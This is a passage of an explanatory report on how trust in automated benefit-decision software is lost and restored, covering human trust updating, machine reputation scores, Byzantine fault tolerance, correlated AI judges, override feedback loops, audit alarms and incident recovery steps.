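Lee and Moray also found that people were slow to hand control back to the automation. Operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances interfered with manual control. Some stayed in manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure, though automatic control was still working.

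### Successes that nobody sees

When distrust keeps people from using a system, they don't see it succeed, so the update rule can't raise their trust. Suppose two failures in a row have lowered a caseworker's trust to 0.44, below the threshold of 0.55. Five successes would bring it back above the threshold. But if the caseworker now decides claims by hand and never looks at the software's recommendations, their trust stays at 0.44 whether engineers raise the software's accuracy to 97% or to 99.9%.

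This is a stronger obstacle than the heavy weight people give to failures, which only delays recovery. It also differs from the problem in the colour experiment, where participants saw the aid's recommendation on every trial but had no way to judge it. An office can cause either problem, by hiding the software's output from staff or by showing it without the correct answer.

Even when people see a system succeed, they may not give it credit. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a simulated course schedule with a human adviser. Some advisers worked alone, some asked an AI to check their work, and some had an AI that monitored it automatically. Some advisers missed an invalid course, but a person or an AI always corrected the mistake, so every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

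Participants had less trust in advisers who had made mistakes and were less willing to use them again. The AI that caught the mistakes did not gain any trust. Each person went through the process only once, so the experiment can't show whether a long record of corrections would eventually increase trust in the AI. It does suggest that claimants, who deal with an office and can't check its software, may judge the office by its visible mistakes and hardly notice the ones a new system prevents. This is one reason researchers also study whether apologies and explanations can restore trust.

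### Differences between people

Averages can conceal very different reactions. If half the staff of an office regain all their trust and the other half regain none, the average is the same as if everyone had regained half. Strickland and colleagues found that no single learning rule described all their participants. For 83% of them, one rule clearly fitted better than the others, but the best rule varied from person to person. The two versions of the delta rule together fitted best in 26% to 61% of these clear cases, depending on the condition.

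In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) grouped 130 participants by how their trust in an automated threat detector changed. Participants kept a moving circle on target while the detector told them whether drone photographs showed a threat. After each of 100 trials, they saw whether the detector had been right and then rated their trust in it. Of the three groups, Bayesian decision makers adjusted their trust roughly in line with the evidence, oscillators' trust swung widely, and disbelievers had very little trust throughout. Disbelievers tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less of the technology. A model that used seven personal characteristics put 70% of people in the right group, so it makes too many mistakes for an employer to use it to choose staff for retraining.

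Disbelief could be reasonable in this experiment. The detector's overall accuracy was between 62% and 70%. In the least accurate version, only eight of the 44 alarms were real, although the detector was right 54 of the 56 times it reported no threat. Users of that version had good reason to check its alarms, and disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector blindly.

Each participant's detector kept the same reliability throughout, so the study doesn't show which people would regain trust in a system that had improved. Chung and Yang describe a study by Liu and colleagues that comes closer to showing this. It divided people using an automated vehicle into a confident group and a sceptical one. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly when the vehicle failed and regained more of it.

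### When performance falls and trust does not

The opposite failure is complacency, as aboard the *Royal Majesty*. In the colour experiment, participants whose aid's accuracy declined from 100% to 50% lost trust only after a delay, and their own accuracy fell with the aid's. Freel and colleagues cite earlier work by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people still relied on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

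Muir and Moray found in 1996 that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted. They also monitored automation less the more they trusted it. Monitoring doesn't always help either, because people may check only some of the relevant information, discount whatever contradicts the system, or look directly at an error without noticing it.

Under the same update rule, people can trust a less accurate system more than a more accurate one if they check its decisions less often. Suppose one caseworker checks every decision made by software that is right 97% of the time. As before, their trust averages 0.84. A second caseworker uses software that is right only 90% of the time, checks one decision in 20 at random and assumes that the rest are correct. This caseworker notices an error in only one decision in 200, so their trust averages 0.97.

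If the second caseworker started checking every decision, their trust would fall towards 0.60 even though the software had not changed. A manager who looked only at trust ratings might conclude that something had just gone wrong.

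## How do machines lose trust in one another, and how is it restored?

Automated decision systems depend on other machines as well as people. The benefits software takes earnings figures from employers' payroll programs, and a payment program acts on the benefits software's decisions. When engineers say one machine trusts another, they mean it has a rule for accepting the other's data or actions, since a program has no attitudes.

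The simplest rule for trust between machines is a fixed list of approved senders. If a payroll program on the list starts sending garbled figures, the benefits software keeps accepting them until somebody edits the list. Other rules respond automatically, either by scoring each component's past behavior or by sending the same query to several components and comparing the results.

### Reputation scores

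A reputation score is a number one machine uses to summarise another's past conduct and decide whether to rely on it. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, a scoring model for networks that programs with different owners can join and leave freely. The paper defines trust as one program's estimate of the probability that another will perform a particular action, made before the first program can check the action and when the result affects it. This definition keeps the uncertainty and exposure to harm in Lee and See's, but treats trust as a probability estimate rather than an attitude.

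FIRE uses four sources of evidence:

- Interaction trust comes from the program's own dealings with the other one.
- Role-based trust comes from rules that the owner writes, for example that programs with the same owner are honest.
- Witness reputation comes from the reports of other programs.
- Certified reputation comes from references that a program collects from its past partners and presents itself.

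References help a new system gain trust. For example, a payroll program that has never exchanged data with the benefits office could present ratings from the tax authority's system, though its owner has an incentive to show only the good ones.

In FIRE, each rating runs from −1 to +1, and the score is an average that gives recent ratings more weight. If a rating loses half its weight in five days, it has a quarter left after ten. FIRE also calculates how reliable the score is. Reliability rises with the amount of recent evidence and falls when ratings disagree, so a perfect score based on one rating is less reliable than one based on ten.

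In simulations, programs that used FIRE chose better partners than those that used the rival models. But the simulated programs all reported honestly, which Huynh and colleagues admit is unrealistic for an open network. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other.

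False complaints can damage trust too. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that police could plant distrust at a weak link in a criminal network and let it spread. An attacker could do the same to machines by filing false reports about a reliable payroll program until other programs refuse its data. Jøsang and Ismail defend against this by giving less weight to reports from components with low scores, but that doesn't help if the attacker has built up a high score.

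### Why old reports have to fade

Jøsang and Ismail's own score is simple enough to work out by hand:

score = (good reports + 1) / (good reports + bad reports + 2)

A component with no history scores 0.5, and one with seven good reports and one bad one scores 0.8. Every score includes one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one, so a single good report can't produce a perfect score.

In this form, the score responds slowly to change, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, which shrinks the existing counts each time a new report arrives. The table shows a payroll program's score during a long period of good performance, a fault and a repair, with and without a 10% shrinkage.

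| Reports | Every report keeps its full weight | Past counts shrink by 10% at each report |
|---|---|---|
| 98 good | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| then 10 bad | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| then 15 good | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Suppose the benefits software accepts data from any program that scores at least 0.80. With forgetting, the payroll program would fall below that level after two bad reports in a row, compared with 24 without it.

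Forgetting also throws away useful evidence. If the counts shrink by 10% with each new report, they never add up to more than ten reports, however long the history. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) examines this loss and puts the limit at eight, but its own formula gives ten. One bad report lowers the score of a component with a spotless record from 0.92 to 0.83, which is also the average score of a component that is right only 90% of the time. A machine that relied on this score could not easily distinguish the benefits software at 97% accuracy from the same software after the faulty update.

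With slower forgetting, a machine would separate the two levels better but take longer to register a fault. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote a rule that sets the factor at 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of reports over which a component's behaviour is likely to stay the same. A factor of 0.9 therefore suits a component that changes about every ten reports. They point out that the rule does not include a method for estimating *m*. A machine could also keep both a slow and a fast estimate, as people do in Strickland and colleagues' model.

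Some working systems use scores of this kind. Storj Labs has a network that stores customers' files on other people's computers. Its published code rates each storage node with the beta method and a forgetting factor (Storj Labs, 2022).

### Components that alternate between good and bad conduct

A score that discounts old reports recovers quickly, which helps components that engineers have repaired. After 100 bad reports and no good ones, a component needs 403 good reports to reach a score of 0.80 if every report keeps its full weight, but only 19 if past counts shrink by 10% with each new report.

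An attacker can exploit a trust score that forgets old results. A component could give ten bad results, then sixteen good ones, and keep repeating the pattern. Its score would be back above 0.80 before each run of bad results, even though 38% of its results were bad. Without forgetting, the score would settle at about 0.62. The attack works only if other components keep using or testing the attacker's component while its score is low.

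One defence is to let bad reports fade more slowly than good ones. If the count of bad reports shrinks by only 2% at each new report, the payroll program in the table needs 82 good reports to return to 0.80 after its ten bad ones, instead of 15. This penalises an honest program heavily for a brief fault. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, propose a scheme meant to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malice. They report advantages over existing schemes in a simulated network of wireless sensors. Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, also used simulation, and found that trust scores improved the flow of data between devices that relay each other's messages. An attacker who studies the scoring rule may find a pattern of behaviour that the simulations left out.

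A low score can also get stuck. If the benefits software refuses a program's data and nobody tests the program, no new reports arrive, and its beta score stays at 0.37 even if the program has been thoroughly repaired. A caseworker's trust gets stuck in the same way if they never look at the repaired software's recommendations. FIRE gives ratings less weight as they age, but this doesn't raise the score, because all the old ratings lose weight in the same proportion and their average stays the same. The score does become less reliable, so FIRE gives more weight to other evidence, such as references, which can help a repaired program regain trust.

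### Voting among copies

When a service can't wait for a bad record to build up, engineers can run several copies of a program and compare their answers. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, by Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov, addresses Byzantine faults, in which a component may do anything, including sending different answers to different recipients. Bugs, operators' mistakes and attacks can all cause these faults.

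Castro and Liskov's method needs 3*f* + 1 copies to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so it needs four copies to tolerate one fault. The system has to act on three answers, because the faulty copy may never reply. But the missing answer may belong to a sound copy on a slow connection, in which case one of the three answers is from the faulty copy. The two sound answers still outvote it. With only three copies, the system would have to act on two answers, which could tie if one came from the faulty copy.

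A user of the service accepts a result once *f* + 1 copies have returned it, without needing to know which copies are faulty. At most *f* copies are faulty, so at least one of the matching results comes from a sound copy.

Faults can still accumulate over the years until there are more than the system can tolerate. In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, Castro and Liskov (2000) therefore restore every copy periodically, even when no one has noticed a fault, because a copy under an attacker's control may appear to work normally. The system then tolerates any number of faults over its lifetime, provided fewer than a third of the copies become faulty within one "window of vulnerability", roughly the time it takes to restore them all. In their experiments, they could keep this window to between two and ten minutes with little delay to users.

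A timer starts each copy's recovery. The copy saves its data and restarts with program code from a disk that nobody can alter remotely. It then replaces the keys that it and the other copies use to authenticate messages, since an attacker may have learned the old ones. Finally, it compares its data with the other copies' and fetches replacements for anything out of date or corrupt. The copies take turns recovering. Castro and Liskov insist that each copy keep working during its recovery because most recovering copies are healthy, and taking a healthy one out of service could itself push the system over its limit.

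### When the copies fail together

Voting among copies of a system helps only to the extent that the copies fail at different times. Suppose three AI judges assess each benefit claim, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the office follows the majority. If their errors are independent, exactly two judges are wrong 2.7% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the office is paying for three judges that are no more accurate than one.

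Real judges probably fall in between. In the middle row of this table, the judges all give the same verdict on a random half of the claims and err independently on the rest.

| How the judges err | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Together on half of the claims | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

In the middle case, no number of extra judges can bring the error rate below 5%.

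Shared errors also make agreement misleading. If three judges are each right on 90% of claims and err independently, they agree on 73% of claims, and only about one unanimous verdict in 730 is wrong. If they always err on the same claims, they agree every time, and one unanimous verdict in ten is wrong. An office whose judges agree more often than their individual accuracy would predict should suspect that they share a weakness.

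Shared flaws are a serious problem for systems whose components all use the same AI model. An office might have one agent read a claim, another decide it and a third review the decision. If all three run on one model that misreads a certain kind of payslip, the reviewer is likely to misread it too. Running four copies of the model on four servers would protect the office against a broken server but not against the misreading. Restoring the copies from a clean original wouldn't help either, because the original has the same flaw.

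Castro and Liskov also require that non-faulty copies give identical results when they start from the same state and receive the same requests. Language models often word the same answer differently, so a vote among them needs answers that a program can compare, such as "approve" or "refuse".

Separately written programs reduce shared errors but don't eliminate them. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post on Castro and Liskov's original paper, warns that this approach is difficult and not always effective, because many developers make similar mistakes. AI models from different companies may also make similar mistakes if they are trained on much the same text. The office may do better with different kinds of judge, such as hand-written rules for earnings and a caseworker for disputes about couples.

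Giving two judges the same 1,000 claims with known answers shows how often they make the same errors. If each gets 100 wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about ten. If they are both wrong on 60, the second judge adds little protection.

### Readmitting a component

Reputation systems and fault-tolerant systems each supply part of a procedure for bringing a faulty component back:

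1. Isolate the component, so that others stop acting on its data.
2. Restore it from a version known to be good, and check its stored data against a sound source.
3. Issue new credentials, so that anyone who stole the old keys can't send messages in its name.
4. Put it on probation, during which others compare its answers with the right ones but give them little or no weight.
5. Restore its full weight once its answers meet a standard that engineers set beforehand.

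The staged return of a whole service follows similar steps, but it also has to deal with the people whom the failure harmed.

Castro and Liskov omit isolation and probation. They can do without them because they know exactly what code a restored copy is running, and the other copies outvote it if it is still faulty. The benefits office has neither safeguard when an outside company says it has fixed its payroll program. The office has to judge the repair by its results, so it needs a probation period.

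When a component receives new credentials, its old record can be kept or discarded. Suppose the payroll program returns under a new name with an empty record. With a 10% shrinkage, its score reaches 0.80 after four good reports, compared with 15 under its old name, so any component with a poor record would gain by changing its name. SPORAS, an early system described by Huynh and colleagues, removes this incentive by giving newcomers the lowest possible score, but this also penalizes honest newcomers. A better solution is to change the keys and keep the identity. In Castro and Liskov's design, each copy has a permanent private key inside a secure chip, and restoration replaces only the temporary keys it uses for messages.

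An office that keeps the identity still has to decide how much the old record should count. If engineers have found the cause and removed it, the ten bad reports are weak evidence about the repaired program, and it is fair to give it a new score and a proper probation. If nobody knows the cause, the old record is still the best evidence available.

### Trust among AI agents

Language-model agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. When they work in a chain, each may build on the previous one's mistakes. If each of five agents introduces an error 2% of the time and none of them corrects what it receives, 9.6% of the final results contain an error. A check between stages helps, but less if the checker tends to miss the same errors as the other agents.

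Errors can also appear better supported as agents repeat them. Suppose one agent reports that a payroll program is reliable, and two others repeat this without testing it. A fourth agent that counts all three reports gives the program a beta score of 0.80, when the single real observation justifies only 0.67. Jøsang and Ismail's method for combining reports assumes that nobody counts the same evidence twice. In FIRE, each rating identifies the interaction it refers to, so a recipient could detect the repetition. Agents that summarise one another's findings in ordinary prose can easily lose that information.

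An agent's record of finished tasks may not show how well it copes with trouble. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten methods for controlling agents on 400 simulated household tasks. It defined measures for three of Woods's four concepts (rebound, robustness and graceful extensibility). It measures rebound as "recovery cost", the extra planning, movement and risk from when an agent goes off course until its work is acceptable again, relative to how much of the task remained.

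Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed almost the same share of tasks, 56.3% and 55.8%, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8. Among completed tasks, physical disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. A reputation score based only on completed tasks would be nearly the same for both methods, even though one had far less spare capacity.

The experiment provides limited evidence about trust between agents because it measured how they recover from disturbances, not whether one agent's errors spread to others or how agents decide whom to believe. An AI model also supplied some of the judgements of progress behind the scores, so the measurements share some of the problems of AI judges. The argument that chains and repeated reports create a risk is based on arithmetic, and the size of that risk depends on how often real agents check what they receive.

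### When people's overrides become training data

People's distrust can also make a machine worse. Suppose engineers have brought the benefits software back to 97% accuracy, but caseworkers who remember the fault still override many of its decisions. They overturn a tenth of the right decisions and two thirds of the wrong ones:

| Software's decision | Number a day | Overridden | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
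| Right | 1,940 | 194 | 1,746 |
| Wrong | 60 | 40 | 20 |

They make 234 overrides a day, and 83% of these replace a right decision with a wrong one. The office would do better to accept every software decision, because with the overrides only 89.3% of its final decisions are right. A manager who counts each override as a software error will estimate the software's accuracy at 88.3% and may conclude that the repair failed.

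The damage lasts longer if engineers train the next version on the final decisions, because more than a tenth of those examples are now wrong. A learning program may average out much of the error if the wrong examples are scattered at random. But caseworkers are more likely to override decisions on claims that resemble those that went wrong before, such as claims from people with two jobs. The next version may then learn to get these claims wrong. When caseworkers notice, they will have good reason to distrust the system and will override it more.

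Too much trust can produce a similar loop. If caseworkers accept everything, all 60 daily errors enter the training data as correct decisions, and the next version learns to repeat them.

The office can interrupt both loops if it stops treating a caseworker's decision as proof of the right answer. Each day, it could give a random sample of overridden and accepted decisions to a second caseworker who doesn't know what the software or the first caseworker decided. In a sample of 50 overrides, about 41 would turn out to be mistaken. Engineers could then train the next version of the software on the reviewed cases, and managers could show caseworkers which of their overrides had been wrong.

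## How can an organisation tell that performance or trust is slipping?

An organisation needs to measure how well its system performs separately from how people rely on it, because either can slip without the other. Managers at the benefits office could judge performance from audits of finished decisions, sudden changes in incoming claims and, eventually, successful appeals. They could judge reliance from how often caseworkers override the software, how long they spend on each recommendation, and whether they have started using private workarounds.

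*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists several signals of slipping performance or trust for hospitals, including clusters of overrides, near misses and the time clinicians take to process the software's output. It suggests that senior clinicians and safety teams review these signals on a fixed schedule, and again after any incident, software update or sudden change in performance.

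### Why the number of overrides misleads

Suppose caseworkers normally override 2% of the software's right decisions and half of its wrong ones. The table compares a normal day with two days on which overrides have almost doubled.

| What has happened | Right decisions overridden | Wrong decisions overridden | All overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 39 of 1,940 | 30 of 60 | 69 |
| The software has got worse | 36 of 1,800 | 100 of 200 | 136 |
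| Staff have lost faith in it | 97 of 1,940 | 39 of 60 | 136 |

Engineers should look for a fault if the software has got worse, but if staff have lost faith in software that still works, managers should show them evidence that it does. The organisation can't tell which response it needs from the total of 136 overrides, but it can from a blind review of them. About 74% of overrides are correct when the software has got worse and only 29% when staff have lost faith, so a second caseworker reviewing a sample of 20 would agree with about 15 in the first case and six in the second.

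A fall in overrides is just as ambiguous, because the software may have improved or staff may have stopped reading the files. The time spent on each file helps distinguish the two, since a caseworker who approves a twelve-page file in four seconds has not read it.

Managers should also avoid setting targets for overrides. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops and a review of 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A major problem named by workshop participants was Goodhart's law, the tendency for a measure to become less informative once people are under pressure to meet it. Caseworkers who must keep overrides below 3% could enter a claimant's details in whatever way gets the answer they want.

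Staff can lose trust in the software before they start relying on it less, so the office could also ask them occasionally how much they trust it with each kind of claim. But participants in the workshops warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy, so talking to a few randomly chosen caseworkers may be more informative.

### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

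More precise measures of reliance require the caseworker to decide a claim before seeing the software's recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the two scores that researchers now often use:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the software was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the software's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the software was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept their own answer.

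Suppose two caseworkers take a test in which each disagrees with the software on 60 claims. The software is right on 40 of them and wrong on 20.

| Caseworker | Switched when the software was right | Kept their answer when it was wrong | Switched overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 40 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| B | 38 of 40 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

The last column is what *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. It is the same for A and B, but A ends up with 38 right answers on these claims and B with 54.

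Both scores leave out claims where the caseworker agreed with the software from the start, because agreement doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. If the caseworker and the software make the same mistake, the claimant still gets a wrong decision, so the office also needs audits.

The scores need adjusting when an answer can be more or less wrong. For numerical estimates, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which studied advice from language models, counts a switch to a less wrong answer as good reliance. If a claimant is due 500, the caseworker says 400 and the software says 480, the caseworker should switch to 480.

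In ordinary work, wrong advice is too rare to produce a score quickly. A caseworker who handles 40 claims a day with software that is 97% accurate sees about one wrong recommendation a day. The office could instead use invented claims with known answers and attach wrong recommendations to some of them. It could include these claims in training sessions, or in the normal queue if staff know about the practice and no payment can result. Engineers could also test the software by running the same claims through it after every update.

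Caseworkers may behave differently in a test than in their ordinary work. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment with 199 people in which interfaces that made users think harder about an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. Asking caseworkers for a first answer might have the same effect, which would make them look more careful than they usually are. A test with many wrong recommendations may also make them more suspicious than usual. The research offers little guidance on experienced staff, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without relevant expertise. Few studies follow how reliance develops over time.

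### An alarm for rising errors

Suppose a second caseworker audits a random one in 50 of the software's decisions, or 40 a day. On average, these contain about one error if the software is wrong 3% of the time, and four if it is wrong 10% of the time. Three errors in a day could easily occur at either error rate, so the office needs to combine several days' results.

A cumulative-sum chart detects slipping performance with a running total. Each audited case changes the total by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that result's probability at a 10% error rate to its probability at a 3% error rate.

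- An error adds ln(0.10 / 0.03) = 1.204.
- A correct decision subtracts 0.075, because ln(0.90 / 0.97) = −0.075.

The total never goes below zero, so a long period of good performance can't delay the detection of a later fault. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 4. If the total starts at zero, four errors are enough to trigger the alarm, provided no more than ten correct decisions occur among them.

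At a 10% error rate, each audited case adds an average of 0.1 × 1.204 − 0.9 × 0.075 = 0.053 to the total. The total reaches 4 after roughly 75 cases, or about two days, during which the office makes about 280 more wrong decisions than usual. The exact average is lower, at about 67 cases, because the total can't fall below zero.

At a 3% error rate, each case subtracts 0.037 on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. But occasionally several errors will occur close together by chance and set off a false alarm. The office can make false alarms rarer by raising the alarm level, but it will then take longer to notice a real fault.

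| Alarm level | Average wait when errors reach 10% | Average time between false alarms at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 audited cases (just over a day) | about 700 cases (18 working days) |
| 4 | 67 cases (under two days) | about 2,200 cases (55 working days) |
| 5 | 85 cases (just over two days) | about 6,300 cases (158 working days) |

Lowering the alarm level from 4 to 3 catches the fault half a day sooner and avoids about 70 wrong decisions, but makes false alarms three times as common. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the office does when the alarm sounds. If it withdraws the software every time, a false alarm every 18 days is too many. If it first audits another 200 decisions, at a cost of 1,000, it can expect to find about six errors if the software is fine and 20 if it is faulty, so it can tolerate the extra false alarms.

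Rao and colleagues report that one workshop participant was unsure what to do with the information once monitoring had detected an anomaly. A public body can have a legal duty to monitor its system and still ignore the warnings, so it should decide in advance who will act on each alarm.

This alarm is much slower to detect smaller declines. If accuracy falls to 94%, the average wait is about 210 audited cases, or more than five days, even though checking every claim is already cheaper at that point than accepting every decision. The office could run a second chart designed to detect a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6%. It could also audit one decision in 25, which would halve the wait in days but double the daily cost of audits from 200 to 400 and make false alarms twice as frequent.

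### Outcomes that arrive late or never

These audits work only if the second caseworker can establish the right answer straight away. For some claims, the office may not know it until an appeal ends months later. Appeals also reveal only some errors, because people who are overpaid have no reason to appeal, and some people who wrongly lose money don't appeal either.

In the meantime, the office can watch for changes it can detect without knowing the right answers. Suppose the software normally refuses 400 claims a day, and all 140 extra errors after the faulty update are wrongful refusals. Refusals rise to 540 a day. If claims are independent of one another, the normal daily variation is about 18, so the rise is obvious on the first day, before the audit alarm would usually sound. But if half of the extra errors are wrongful refusals and half are wrongful payments, the office still refuses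 400 claims a day and can't detect the errors this way.

A change in the figures also doesn't prove a fault. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for separate statistical tests of whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen. They distinguish three kinds of change, which a benefits office might meet as follows:

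- In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes. More claimants have two jobs, for example, but the right decision for each kind of claimant stays the same.
- In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, as when a recession makes a larger share of claimants eligible.
- In concept drift, the right answer for the same case changes, as when a new law alters who is eligible.

After a new law takes effect, incoming claims may look the same as before, so a monitor that checks only inputs would not detect wrong decisions. The office would have to compare the software's decisions with the correct ones under the new law.

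An organisation never learns some outcomes. Suppose the office also makes emergency loans, and software predicts which applicants will repay. The software approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 665 of them repay. Nobody learns whether the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, so the software's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% (if all of them would have) to 96.5% (if none would have).

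*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses a similar problem in hospitals. If software clears an X-ray as normal and no radiologist looks at it, the hospital loses its usual comparison between human and machine. The paper suggests that radiologists report on a random selection of the cleared images. But rereading a refused loan application won't show whether the person would have repaid, so the office would have to lend to some of the people the software refused to find out.

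Suppose the office lends to 30 of the 300 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 12 repay. This suggests that 40% of the refused applicants would have repaid and that the software is about 85% accurate overall. With such a small sample, the accuracy could plausibly be from 79% to 89%. The office has also made 18 loans that won't be repaid. It could accept that loss to get the information, but an organisation couldn't run the same experiment where a wrong approval would put someone in danger.

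### Harm to a small group

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 daily claims come from people with two jobs, and a fault makes the software wrong on half of them. The error rate on the other claims stays at 3%, so the overall rate rises only to 3.9%. The random audit includes fewer than one of these two-job claims a day, and the alarm could take weeks to sound.

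The office could audit ten of these claims every day and keep the results separate from the main audit. It would then find about five errors a day instead of one every three days. But it first has to think of checking this group. One interviewee in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* described a model that performed very well on one group and then failed when applied to subgroups.

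Watching every possible group also leads to frequent false alarms. If the office runs 20 charts and each gives a false alarm every 55 working days, it will have one about every three working days. It could raise the alarm level on each chart, which would slow detection, or watch only the groups that past faults or a planned update give it reason to worry about.

### What monitoring has detected in hospitals

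Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Two studies of chest X-rays show what such monitoring can and can't detect.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 appeared. Their software looked for 14 conditions, and its average performance hardly changed during the first wave, even though the patients had clearly changed. A monitor that tracked the images and the software's outputs detected the change, but with a delay.

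The researchers also artificially changed the mix of patients. The monitor could detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in those over 65 had to reach 30% before it was detected. When the researchers increased the share of men, the monitor never detected the change with samples of 500 images, but it detected a 40% increase with samples of 4,000. A small hospital might take months to collect that many images. At two hospital sites examined more closely, average performance scores changed by less than 3%, even when the scores for individual conditions changed more.

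The COVID-19 result supports monitoring the software's inputs as well as its accuracy, but it doesn't show that the software had begun to harm patients. A benefits office that saw a similar change in its claims would have reason to audit more of them, but not yet to withdraw the software.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated monitoring at two NHS hospital trusts by running old X-rays through two commercial AI products. They used cumulative sum charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a product would report each condition, and set the limits so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Most outputs were stable, but four conditions set off alarms. The researchers had no correct answers to check the outputs against, so they couldn't tell whether the products had become less accurate.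 They also ran many charts without adjusting for their number, and acknowledge that some alarms may have been due to chance.

The study also tracked reliance by having four readers at each trust accept or reject the AI's findings on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed steady at one trust and rose at the other, from about 70% to 83% in the fitted model. No reader's agreement changed enough to cross the limits on their own chart. Without right answers to compare against, Luis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rise meant that readers had learned when to rely on the AI or had stopped checking it carefully. The test claims described earlier could settle this.

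The researchers also could not analyse the second trust's inputs and outputs, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted it too late. An office whose appeals take months would need to keep its records for much longer.

### Watching spare capacity

In resilience engineering, a loss of spare capacity is another warning sign, and it can happen while the error rate stays the same. As Hollnagel describes it, the potential to monitor covers what happens inside an organisation as well as outside it.

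Suppose the benefits office has 20 caseworkers who can each check 25 claims a day, giving it a capacity of 500 checks. Over the next year, eight caseworkers leave and complicated claims rise from 200 a day to 260. Total capacity falls to 300 checks a day, and spare capacity falls from 300 to 40. The software is still right 97% of the time and staff still finish every check the same day, so neither the error rate nor the queue shows a problem.

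The difference appears after a setback, such as a payroll failure that leaves 600 extra claims to check. The original office would clear them in two days, while the smaller one would need 15. Managers can therefore gauge spare capacity by how long the office takes to recover from small disruptions, without waiting for a large one. Liu and colleagues recommend recording recovery time along with near misses and overrides. They also suggest occasionally giving less experienced workers tasks without the AI, to see whether they are losing skills they would need if it failed.

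Capacity can also be fragile even in an office with many caseworkers. Liu and colleagues warn that a team may seem well coordinated when every difficult case goes to the same specialist. If one person settles all the disputes about couples, the office could lose that ability if that person resigned. These measures are still proposals, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence about resilience in work with AI is only beginning to emerge.

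Audits also need spare capacity, and in the smaller office the 40 daily audits would use all that remains. A manager with a growing queue might cancel them to get payments out on time. The office would then lose its warning of rising errors when it was least able to cope with a fault.

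## What should happen between the failure and the return to service?

When an audit alarm turns out to signal a real fault, the benefits office has to stop the wrong decisions, keep paying people in the meantime, and work out when the software is fit to use again. This work has eight steps, and each needs somebody in charge and a test for when it is finished.

| Step | Who acts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
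| Contain the fault | The duty manager | No more unchecked decisions go out |
| Switch to the fallback | Team leaders and caseworkers | Staff are deciding urgent claims by hand on time |
| Preserve evidence | Engineers | They have copies of the faulty version, its inputs, decisions and logs |
| Find the cause | Engineers and the supplier | They can reproduce the fault, and the repair removes it |
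| Correct affected decisions | Caseworkers | They have put right every decision the fault changed |
| Shadow running | Engineers and caseworkers | The software passes a test that the office set beforehand |
| Limited return | The service manager | Each stage passes its audit |
| Full return | Someone independent of the repair team | The queue has gone and audits are back to normal |

The steps overlap. Engineers should copy the evidence before they restart or reinstall anything that might overwrite it, and caseworkers can start correcting decisions as soon as they know which claims the fault affected.

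### Stopping the faulty software

Liu and colleagues point out that detecting a problem has limited value if nobody has the authority to pause the system or redirect a case. After the faulty update, the office makes 140 more wrong decisions a day than usual, so if a manager has to wait a day for permission to pause the system, the delay results in another 140 wrong decisions.

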